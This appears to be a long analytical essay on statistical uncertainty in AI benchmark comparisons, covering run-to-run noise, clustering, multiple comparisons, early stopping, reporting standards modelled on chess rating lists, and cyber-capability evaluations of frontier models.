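Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

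Those ranges are wider than the usual difference between two runs because they compare the highest of ten scores with the lowest. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If two equally good models both varied that much, one would lead by 3 points or more in about 16% of single-run comparisons. A company that ran its model three times and published the best score would gain 1.3 points on average.

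In theory, a model at temperature zero gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, but small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic still lead to different answers. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens, then one searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched one file put its new code in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded.

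Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. In one scaffold, it cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which repeating the runs can't reduce.

The exact figures won't apply to today's best models, because the tested combinations averaged between about 16% and 64%, and several models now score above 93% on this benchmark. If the tasks are independent, a model that scores 93% has a run-to-run standard deviation of at most about 1.1 points. The leads between such models are smaller too, so noise is still a problem.

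Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a tester needs nine runs of each model to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. Two runs are enough for a 5-point difference, and one is enough for 10 points. But these runs only show which model is better at those particular 500 tasks.

### These tasks or tasks like them?

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two things a benchmark score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar tasks.

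Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. Suppose the models in the 2-point example each made nine runs of 500 tasks. The margin on their difference would be 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy, because only the runs involve luck. It would be 2.6 points for generalized accuracy, which also depends on the choice of tasks. A 2-point lead would therefore be real on these tasks, but it wouldn't prove that the model leads on similar ones. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of real models differ significantly on one measure but not on the other.

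Wang thinks benchmark accuracy is the right measure only when the tasks themselves matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a set of important unsolved problems. Someone choosing a model to repair their own software needs generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. This statistical method can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its usual form, the probability of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty, much as an Elo prediction depends on the difference between two ratings. The method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but those margins are valid only if its extra assumptions are right.

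The method can also show where repeated runs are most useful. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to the same question varied more between runs on the logic questions than on the table problems, so repetition would reduce the noise more for logic.

The term "similar task" is still open to interpretation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used 100 questions from each subject, each worded in 100 different ways. When they treated all 570,000 answers from each model as separate evidence, they could tell every model apart. When they asked whether the order would hold for new subjects, many models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could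 have been fourth. The order was much more certain when they asked only whether it would hold for new wordings.

Even the margin of error for generalized accuracy accounts only for other tasks that the benchmark's designers might have chosen in the same way, not for how those tasks differ from a customer's.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

A tester who runs 89 tasks five times has 445 results but only 89 tasks. If a model solved a task on the first four attempts, a fifth success adds little information. Statisticians call such related results a cluster, and treating them as independent makes the margin of error too narrow.

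How much too narrow depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report it as a measure of how stable their results are. If the correlation is ρ, then *K* runs of each of *n* tasks are worth about as much as

*nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 89 tasks, five runs and a correlation of 0.65, that is 124 results instead of 445.

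To correct for this, the tester can average the runs of each task first and calculate the standard error from the 89 averages. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which means drawing 89 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each task together, then recalculating the lead. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the leads gives the interval.

In August 2026, Terminal-Bench 2.0's public leaderboard had 52,104 attempts by 26 combinations of model and scaffold. Attempts at the same task tended to have similar results, with intraclass correlations between 0.5 and 0.8, so treating every attempt as independent would have made the uncertainty intervals about half as wide as they should be. When attempts were grouped by task, the difference in score was too small to separate the two entries in 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent ranks. The entries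 ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

Comparing only neighbours makes the leaderboard seem less useful than it is, because they are the closest pairs and every new entry tends to bring them closer. Of all 325 possible pairs, 77% differed by more than chance. The results were good enough to sort the entries into rough tiers, but not to put them in exact order. More runs would have helped only a little. If the noise divides as in the 2-point example, unlimited runs of 89 tasks would still leave a margin of almost 6 points between two entries.

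Questions can form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this clustering made the standard error three times as large.

*TraceDance* (2026) shows a clearer winner. It compares nine models on 107 small benchmarks built from records of real agents at work, and its intervals come from 5,000 bootstrap draws of whole benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.5% (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with 29.3% (24.8% to 34.0%). Although these intervals overlap, Claude came first in 99.9% of the draws, and the interval for its lead over DeepSeek was 1.7 to 6.6 points. The lead can be estimated more precisely than either score because benchmarks that were hard for one model were usually hard for the other. The models in second through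 fifth place could have finished in almost any order, and so could the last four.

### Many comparisons at once

A launch announcement might compare a new model with four rivals on ten benchmarks. If all five models were equally good, each of the 40 comparisons would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the new one, so the announcement would contain one false win on average.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs of models appeared to differ. The Bonferroni correction, which here makes the test for each pair six times as strict, reduced this to about 4%.

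Holm's method controls the same error but misses fewer real differences. The tester ranks the comparisons from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With 36 comparisons, the first must be significant at 0.05/36, the next at 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. That comparison and all the weaker ones count as unproven. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 real questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction.

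Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method to nine models' published MMLU scores in *evalci*. Three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

This is weak evidence that those models were tied. By the unpaired formula, all three gaps would pass an ordinary 5% test without the correction for 36 comparisons. The source gave only total scores, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and calls three an upper limit on the number of gaps that fail the test. If Wang's rule holds for these models, pairing would reduce the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would pass even after correction. However, Chandrahas treated the 14,042 questions as independent, and Neuhof and Benjamini's results suggest that some of the ranking might change with new subjects.

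People need to correct for multiple comparisons when they search a whole table of scores for wins, but not when they pick two models before seeing any scores and compare them on one benchmark.

### Can AI testers stop early?

Fishtest uses SPRT to end a match as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The same idea can work with benchmark tasks if the tester gives them to both models in random order.

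In many recent versions, the tester opens an account with one imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that A is no better than B. Suppose every bet is a quarter of the account. A task that only A solves multiplies the money by 1.25, a task that only B solves multiplies it by 0.75, and any other task leaves it unchanged. If A is no better, the account can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every task and declare A better when the account reaches $20. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) explains that with two exact hypotheses, as in the simplest SPRT, the best way of betting reproduces SPRT.

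In the earlier example with few disagreements, A won 20 tasks and lost 5, so the account would finish at $20.58, which is just enough. With 60 wins and 45 losses, it would finish at $1.56. Even with the best bet size, proving a lead like that would take about 1,400 tasks, and the benchmark has only 500.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real results from 1,000 pairs of leading models that handle both images and text. It checked the results after each batch of questions, using a stricter limit to allow for the repeated checks. When the models were more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When the gap was under 1.2 points, the test typically used the whole benchmark. About a quarter of the pairs had no clear winner at the end.

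Other methods save work by choosing what to test next:

- Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, looked for the best five of 15 models and mostly stopped testing those whose place was already clear. This took 35.5% to 38.4% fewer answers than an earlier sequential method. Deciding only whether one particular model belonged in the top five took 45.6% to 68.4% fewer.
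- Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ranked models by asking people which of two answers they preferred. By choosing prompts that were likely to produce a clear preference, they needed only about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show which method is best. Kuang and Xia's guarantee that the test will eventually finish assumes a supply of new questions and a real gap between the models at the cutoff.

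Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and noted the same obstacle, that distinguishing models with similar performance may require almost the whole benchmark. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) describes a test for a fixed set of questions asked in random order. The test can stop early and still support a conclusion about accuracy on the full set, but it doesn't provide evidence about tasks outside the set.

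This is the biggest difference from chess, where testers can always play more games. A tester who finishes a 500-task benchmark without a winner can only run the same tasks again. In the 2-point example, even unlimited repetition would leave a margin of 2.3 points for generalized accuracy, and reducing it further would require writing new tasks.

SPRT therefore needs a third possible result for when the tasks run out before either model wins. A tester can also decide in advance that a gap of less than, say, 2 points doesn't matter, and stop once the evidence shows the gap is that small. Arviv and colleagues found that this saved many questions when two models were nearly equal.

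Early stopping is most useful during development, when a company has many checkpoints and mainly wants to discard the bad ones. In another test, Arviv and colleagues dropped any model clearly below 60 points and stopped testing the others once the margin was down to 2 points, which used 30% of the full budget. Early stopping is less useful for a launch announcement, because the company will usually want to publish a score on the full benchmark anyway.

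### Leads too large to be luck

Many differences are so large that nobody needs these methods. If two models each attempt *n* independent tasks once, the unpaired margin on their difference is largest when both score about 50%:

largest margin in points = 139 / √*n*

A lead is very unlikely to be chance if it exceeds about 15 points on 89 tasks, 6 points on 500, or 1.2 points on MMLU's 14,042. Readers can apply these limits knowing only the two scores and the number of tasks. For the best result in a table of 36 comparisons, the limits should be about 60% higher.

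The first and last of Chandrahas's nine models were 20.5 points apart, so their order is clear. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4% in the same scaffold, and one run of each would have been enough to show which was better on tasks like these. But Devstral-2 averaged only 34.9% in the other scaffold. That gap is also far too large to be luck, even though the model was the same.

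## What must be published so that others can check a comparison?

CCRL opens each rating list with a few lines explaining how it produced the ratings. The table below lists each part of the heading that Banks posted in December 2025 for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The last column gives the closest equivalent for an AI test.

| Item | CCRL's heading | AI equivalent |
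|---|---|---|
| Time control | Equivalent of 40 moves in 2 minutes | Effort setting or token limit |
| Reference machine | Intel i7-4770K | Company that runs the model |
| Openings | General books, up to 12 moves | Benchmark and its version |
| Outside help | Tablebases for up to five pieces, pondering off | Scaffold and tools |
| Evidence | 799,676 games, 557 programs, 2 testers | Number of tasks and attempts |
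| Calculation | The rating program Bayeselo, 30 November 2025 | Scoring rule and margin of error |

Each engine then gets one line. Torch v4 is first with a rating of 4090 ± 10 from 5,112 games, and Stockfish 17.1 is second with 4081 ± 10, so readers can see that the order of the top two is uncertain. They can also check the rating against the score. Torch scored 63.8% against opponents rated 86.6 points lower on average, close to the 62% that the Elo formula predicts for that gap. A small difference is expected because the opponents' ratings vary and Bayeselo treats draws differently from the formula.

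CCRL is just as exact about versions. It treats Caissa 1.24 on one processor core and on four as separate entrants. The entry "Lc0 0.30.0 CPU-dnnl 791556" identifies Leela's program, the software that runs its network, and the network itself. "Prelude dev (7e63da3)" is an unreleased engine, and the code in brackets identifies the exact state of its source code.

Even so, the heading leaves some things out. In a discussion of CCRL's testing conditions, Kryukov said that some members let the interface end a game early when both engines rate the position as equal. He also said the group was unlikely to publish its benchmark results for members' machines. The list's full title includes "best versions only", so CCRL picks which version of each engine to show. That should exaggerate the ratings only slightly, since newer versions are usually better anyway, and readers can at least see from the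 title that versions were selected.

### What open records allow

CCRL also lets people download its games. Outsiders can then recalculate the ratings with another program, or look for duplicate games like the ones Schröder counted in MChess's matches. They can also leave out some opponents and see what changes, as Grottling did when he deleted 170 games.

The source code of both versions in a Fishtest match is public, so anyone can repeat the match. Readers can also recalculate the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) from the published pair counts without playing a game. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could repeat its matches.

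For an AI benchmark, the equivalent would be a file with one line per attempt, giving the task, the result and the tokens used. Terminal-Bench comes close. It keeps the data behind its leaderboard on a public site, Harbor Hub, handles reports of faulty tasks in the open, and lists the changes made to each task.

### Who runs the tests

In its December update, CCRL thanks six active testers by first name. They are volunteers and don't sell the engines they test, but they get help from people who write engines. Cheng's author, whose engine is 39th on the Fischer Random list, made the group's scripts faster, and Simbelmyne's author now hosts the lists. Either could in theory tamper with a rating, but anyone could recalculate it from the games.

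That protection is weaker for private engines, which outsiders can't run. CCRL generally tests only publicly available engines, but it accepts private and beta versions case by case. If an author releases a beta and says its strength hasn't changed, CCRL moves the beta's games to the released version's name, though it has to take the author's word.

Independent AI testers depend on the companies they test much more than chess engine testers do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR also tested an early snapshot of the model, which it called "Model 3 Early" in another report. Terminal-Bench pays for its leaderboard runs with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. Readers need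 to know all this, although none of it shows that the results are wrong.

Companies can also withdraw access to a model, whereas anyone can still download Stockfish 8. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch in June 2026 and restored it later. During the suspension, nobody outside the company could have repeated a test of either model.

### Three launches from late 2026

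OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 34 rows of capability scores. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 the same month and released Fable 5.2 in November. The table also uses Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June card for Fable 5, details of the 5.1 results from the software company Vellum, and Franzen's (2026) news report on the 5.2 launch, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

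| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Run in a research environment or through the API, which may differ slightly from ChatGPT | 5.1: final snapshot unless stated, with Fable or Mythos named |
| Effort setting | Best score at any effort | 5: maximum effort unless noted. 5.2: second-highest effort on FrontierCode 2.0 |
| Scaffold and changes to the test | Extra instructions on FrontierCode, two changed settings on ARC-AGI-3 | 5.1: three changes to BenchCAD, modified tasks and grading on OSWorld |
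| Attempts | SRE-Bench: one attempt and up to four, reported separately | 5: average of five on coding tests unless noted |
| Uncertainty | No margins in the tables | 5.1: standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Rivals' scores | Some copied, some rerun | 5.1: mostly copied, some rerun |

Both companies disclose far more than two percentages in a table, but neither summarizes the details in a few lines at the top. Readers have to collect them from footnotes and a card of about 200 pages.

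OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort setting favors OpenAI. More effort doesn't always help. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 did worse on FrontierCode 2.0 at its highest setting than at the one below. When a company picks the best setting separately for each benchmark, some of the gain in its scores is therefore luck. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of the five would be 1.7 points too high on average. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

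The missing margins can matter for large leads too. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. If both scores had a standard error of 4 points, the margin on the difference would be about 11 points by the unpaired formula, and the 12-point lead would barely exceed it.

FrontierCode tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. On its main set, Astra scored 53.3%, Opus 5 53.4% and Fable 5 53.5%. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions for the test, including that the goal was "clean, mergeable code". It published them in full and said they resembled part of Codex's instructions and weren't optimised for the test. Astra's result is therefore reasonable as a score for something like Codex. It is less useful for comparing models, because OpenAI mentions the extra instructions only for Astra.

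The scores for rival models in OpenAI's tables come from several sources. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional. For OSWorld 2.0, it used results that the benchmark's creators had reproduced. For BenchCAD, it listed Claude scores from a version of the test that Anthropic had changed in three ways, and it doesn't say in its note whether Astra was tested on the same version. Fable 5.1 has a score in only 16 of the 34 rows.

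Copied and rerun scores can differ. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, OpenAI reported 18.1% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's table, as Vellum reproduces it, listed 19.6%. For Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI listed 17.4% and Anthropic 17.1%. Each company listed the other's model higher than its maker did, so bias toward their own models is an unlikely explanation. The differences are small, but as large as some of the leads that companies advertise.

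Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.2 has a more obvious mismatch in effort settings. Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at its second-highest effort, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. Carbon was still in limited release, so Anthropic may not have had a better figure to use. An independent tester can fill such gaps. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares Carbon and Opus 5.5 with GPT-6.2 Astra at their highest effort settings.

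### When one name covers two models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At the June launch, Anthropic said that if Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request about topics such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but benchmarks contain many more such requests than ordinary use. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the rate of switching to the older model was 100% on ProgramBench, and professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

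Testers have to decide how to score attempts in which an older model helped. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 under two scoring rules, and readers can use these to calculate the result under a third. Vals AI made 267 attempts, presumably three at each of 89 tasks, and an older model helped with 23 of those attempts.

| How to count the 23 attempts | Successes | Score |
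|---|---|---|
| As Fable's own | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| As failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Not at all | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

Testers use all three rules. OpenAI counted the fallback answers on HealthBench Professional. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. OpenAI said that Fable 5.2's leaderboard score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). In an extreme case, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond was either 93% or 56%, depending on how the tester counted refusals.

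The first rule suits customers, because they get the fallback answers too. Someone comparing models would do better to test Mythos, if they can get access. In either case, readers can apply the rule they prefer if the number of fallback attempts and the number that succeeded are published.

### Publishing the best of many

Unpublished results can also make a comparison misleading. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate ratings much like Elo. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies could see how each variant performed and choose which one to make public.

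If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 8 points, the highest rating would be, on average, about 16 points too high by luck alone. The paper describes a real test in which two copies of the same model got ratings 17 points apart.

The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private tests was public and open to every company. They said they published a score only for the model a company released. They also said the paper's simulation was wrong to treat variants as equally good, because companies test variants to find the better ones, and they disputed some of the paper's figures.

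The reply is partly convincing. If the chosen variant collects enough new votes after its release, most of the luck in its rating disappears. But a company that picks from 27 variants by their Arena ratings is still choosing the one Arena voters like best, which may not be the best at anything else. For example, when Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, the version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they updated their rules. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include an Arena rating, though choosing the best of several effort settings is a milder form of the same selection.

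Leaving out tasks can also make a comparison inconclusive. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI had used only 477 of the 500 problems, because the others didn't work on its infrastructure. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing problems, its score would have been 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, 76.1%. Opus's score is inside that range, so we can't tell from the published scores which model did better. We can calculate this range only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it used.

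The simplest protection is for a company to state how many variants, settings and runs it tried, and to retest the one it chose on fresh tasks or votes. Similarly, Fishtest keeps failed tests on record and measures the total gain separately.

### Version numbers for benchmarks

Testers must also publish the benchmark's version with each score. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Vals AI's test and 55.8% on version 4.0 in OpenAI's table. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 in September on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. By November, Artificial Analysis had revised the index, and the model's score was about 57. A reader who didn't know about the revision might think the model had got worse.

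Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used a three-part number that tells testers what to do with old results:

| Part that changes | Example of a new version | What changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0.0 | Tasks, instructions, tools or resources | Rerun the models |
| Second | 4.1.0 | The program that checks the answers | Regrade the saved answers |
| Third | 4.0.1 | Documentation and other details that don't affect results | Reuse the scores |

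Under these rules, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number, because it changed the resources for some tasks. Testers can regrade only if they have kept the models' finished work, which is another reason to save every attempt. CCRL never has to regrade, since the rules of chess decide who won. But it moved its old blitz games to an archive after changing the clock, which is roughly equivalent to assigning a new first number.

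Corrections to an announcement need a record too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 begins with a list of changes made two days after publication. Anthropic had named the wrong effort setting for one benchmark and had printed "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on several figures. Publishing such a list is good practice and takes almost no work. This one also shows how easily even Anthropic's own staff can mix up the two names.

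### NIST's draft guidance

AI testers have no shared equivalent of CCRL's heading. The closest thing to an official standard in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, which the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover setting a test's purpose and choosing benchmarks to match, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test, build or use AI systems.

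The guidance is voluntary. NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and asked for comments on which of its practices were already established. The comment period ended on March 31, but NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version by early December. In July, an international network of government AI institutes still referred readers to AI 800-2 for tests of agents. The network's own guide, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out such tests because they raise extra questions, such as how to design the scaffold.

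### Secrecy, cost and trade secrets

The best objection to publishing tasks is that companies can train on them, on purpose or by accident. NIST is starting a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But a tester who keeps the tasks secret can still publish a table of which numbered tasks each model solved, and an outsider needs only that table to calculate the paired margin of error. The tester can release the tasks once they have been replaced, much as TCEC's openings become public when the final is played.

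Secret tasks are also hard to protect from the company that runs the model. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private questions from Fable 5. Anthropic says it won't train on this data, but outsiders can't check that either.

Cost is a good reason not to repeat some tests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, single runs of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, cost $20,700 and $25,100. Five runs at those prices would cost more than $100,000. Other tests are less expensive, and Vals AI spent $1,481 running Fable 5.1 on its benchmark of AI research. But cost does not justify withholding the settings, the number of attempts or the results of runs a company has already paid for.

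Companies can justifiably keep some trade secrets, such as how they trained a model. Chess testers have never needed that kind of information. They rated many commercial engines without seeing the source code, because they had a fixed version that they could run themselves. Publishing an effort setting or the number of attempts reveals very little to a competitor.

Full transcripts are harder to publish, because a rival could use a model's written reasoning to train its own model. Companies can publish the final answers, token counts and scores without that reasoning. OpenAI released the complete proofs of two results on prime numbers that it announced alongside GPT-6 Astra, but only an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

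## What changes when the capability being compared is dangerous?

A chess rating list shows which engine is stronger under equal conditions. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much harm a skilled and well-funded person could do with it. A comparison with another model doesn't show this, because two models can be equally capable and both too dangerous to release. They can also get equally low scores because the test gave neither enough time.

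Giving every model the same budget can mislead, as The Last Ones shows. This simulated attack on a company's network, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If a tester had given every model 10 million, the comparison would have been fair, but no model would have completed the attack. An attacker could use a larger budget, and a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about $85.

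### Matched tests and best-effort tests

A matched comparison gives each model the same tasks, scaffold and number of tokens. It can show which model is ahead and how quickly models are improving. In a best-effort test, the testers try to find the most one model can do, so they give it a large budget and keep improving its prompts, tools and scaffold.

Neither test can replace the other. If testers spend a month improving one model's scaffold and a day on its rival's, they can't tell from the two scores which model is stronger. If they treat both models identically, they may underestimate both.

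AISI runs tests of both kinds. To track progress over time, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. AISI keeps the token limit for much the same reason that TCEC uses unbalanced openings. Without the limit, the newest models solve nearly everything, and the test can no longer measure their abilities. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

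The token limit has a large effect on the estimates. AISI measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. For the leading models, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the higher limit.

A low token limit may still put models in the right order. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks, Opus 4.6 was still GLM-5.2's closest match.

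The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, sets a sensible minimum for how much effort a best-effort test should involve. Developers must elicit at least as much from a model as the relevant misusers could, for example by adjusting its compute, scaffold and tools or by training it further. But nobody knows exactly what misusers could manage, and they have years to find better methods after the test ends, so even a good best-effort score is only a lower bound.

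### GPT-5.5 and two versions of Mythos

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Later that month AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Each model attempted a set of short hacking exercises and two simulated network attacks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes five attempts at each of the harder exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each attempt at a simulated attack could use up to 100 million tokens.

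In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The table combines AISI's reports with the expert scores in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Test | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exercises | 68.6% | 71.4% | Not given |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in the May report | 6 of 10 |
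| Cooling Tower | Not completed | Not completed | 3 of 10 |

The Decoder reported that the gap on the expert exercises was within the margin of error. The scores it gives for four models all correspond to whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, so AISI probably ran 21 exercises five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72 times, a difference of three.

Repeated attempts at the same exercise also tend to give similar results. If they are as similar as on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 105 attempts provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. The margin of error on the 2.8-point gap would then be more than 20 points by the unpaired formula. AISI's April report gave Mythos a score of 73%, so the published score for Mythos changed by more than the gap between the two models.

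Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cited the 2 and 3 completed attacks as evidence that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos, and said that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos on the short exercises. But those results came from the earlier Mythos checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version in April. The reports of a near tie were therefore reasonable for the checkpoint AISI had tested, but didn't apply to the model people were using.

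### Six out of ten against three

The newer Mythos completed The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, but with only ten attempts each, luck could easily produce that result.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily. The two models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. Suppose they were equally good, so that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the chance that Mythos would get at least six of the nine is

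[C(10,6)C(10,3) + C(10,7)C(10,2) + C(10,8)C(10,1) + C(10,9)C(10,0)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

GPT-5.5 was just as likely to get at least six, so the chance of a split this uneven in either direction is about 0.37.

The result is equally weak evidence that the models perform the same. A standard 95% interval (Newcombe's) for the difference in their success rates runs from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 in Mythos's favour. Even if the true rates were 60% and 30%, a test with ten attempts per model would find a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. The tester would need about 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

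In Cooling Tower, every model except the newer Mythos failed all ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. Including both simulations in the calculation, but keeping their results separate, reduces the 0.37 to about 0.07. That suggests Mythos was better at these attacks, but two simulations are a tiny sample of the networks an attacker might face.

The average success rate may also be the wrong thing to compare. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling the rate to 60% raises that chance to 99.99%. Raising the rate from zero to 10% adds much more risk, because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts goes from zero to 65%.

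A model with a 26% success rate would still score 0 out of 10 about 5% of the time, so that score doesn't show that the rate is zero.

These calculations probably exaggerate what repeated attempts could achieve against a well-defended company. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the rest. The calculations are more realistic when an attacker can choose among many poorly defended targets.

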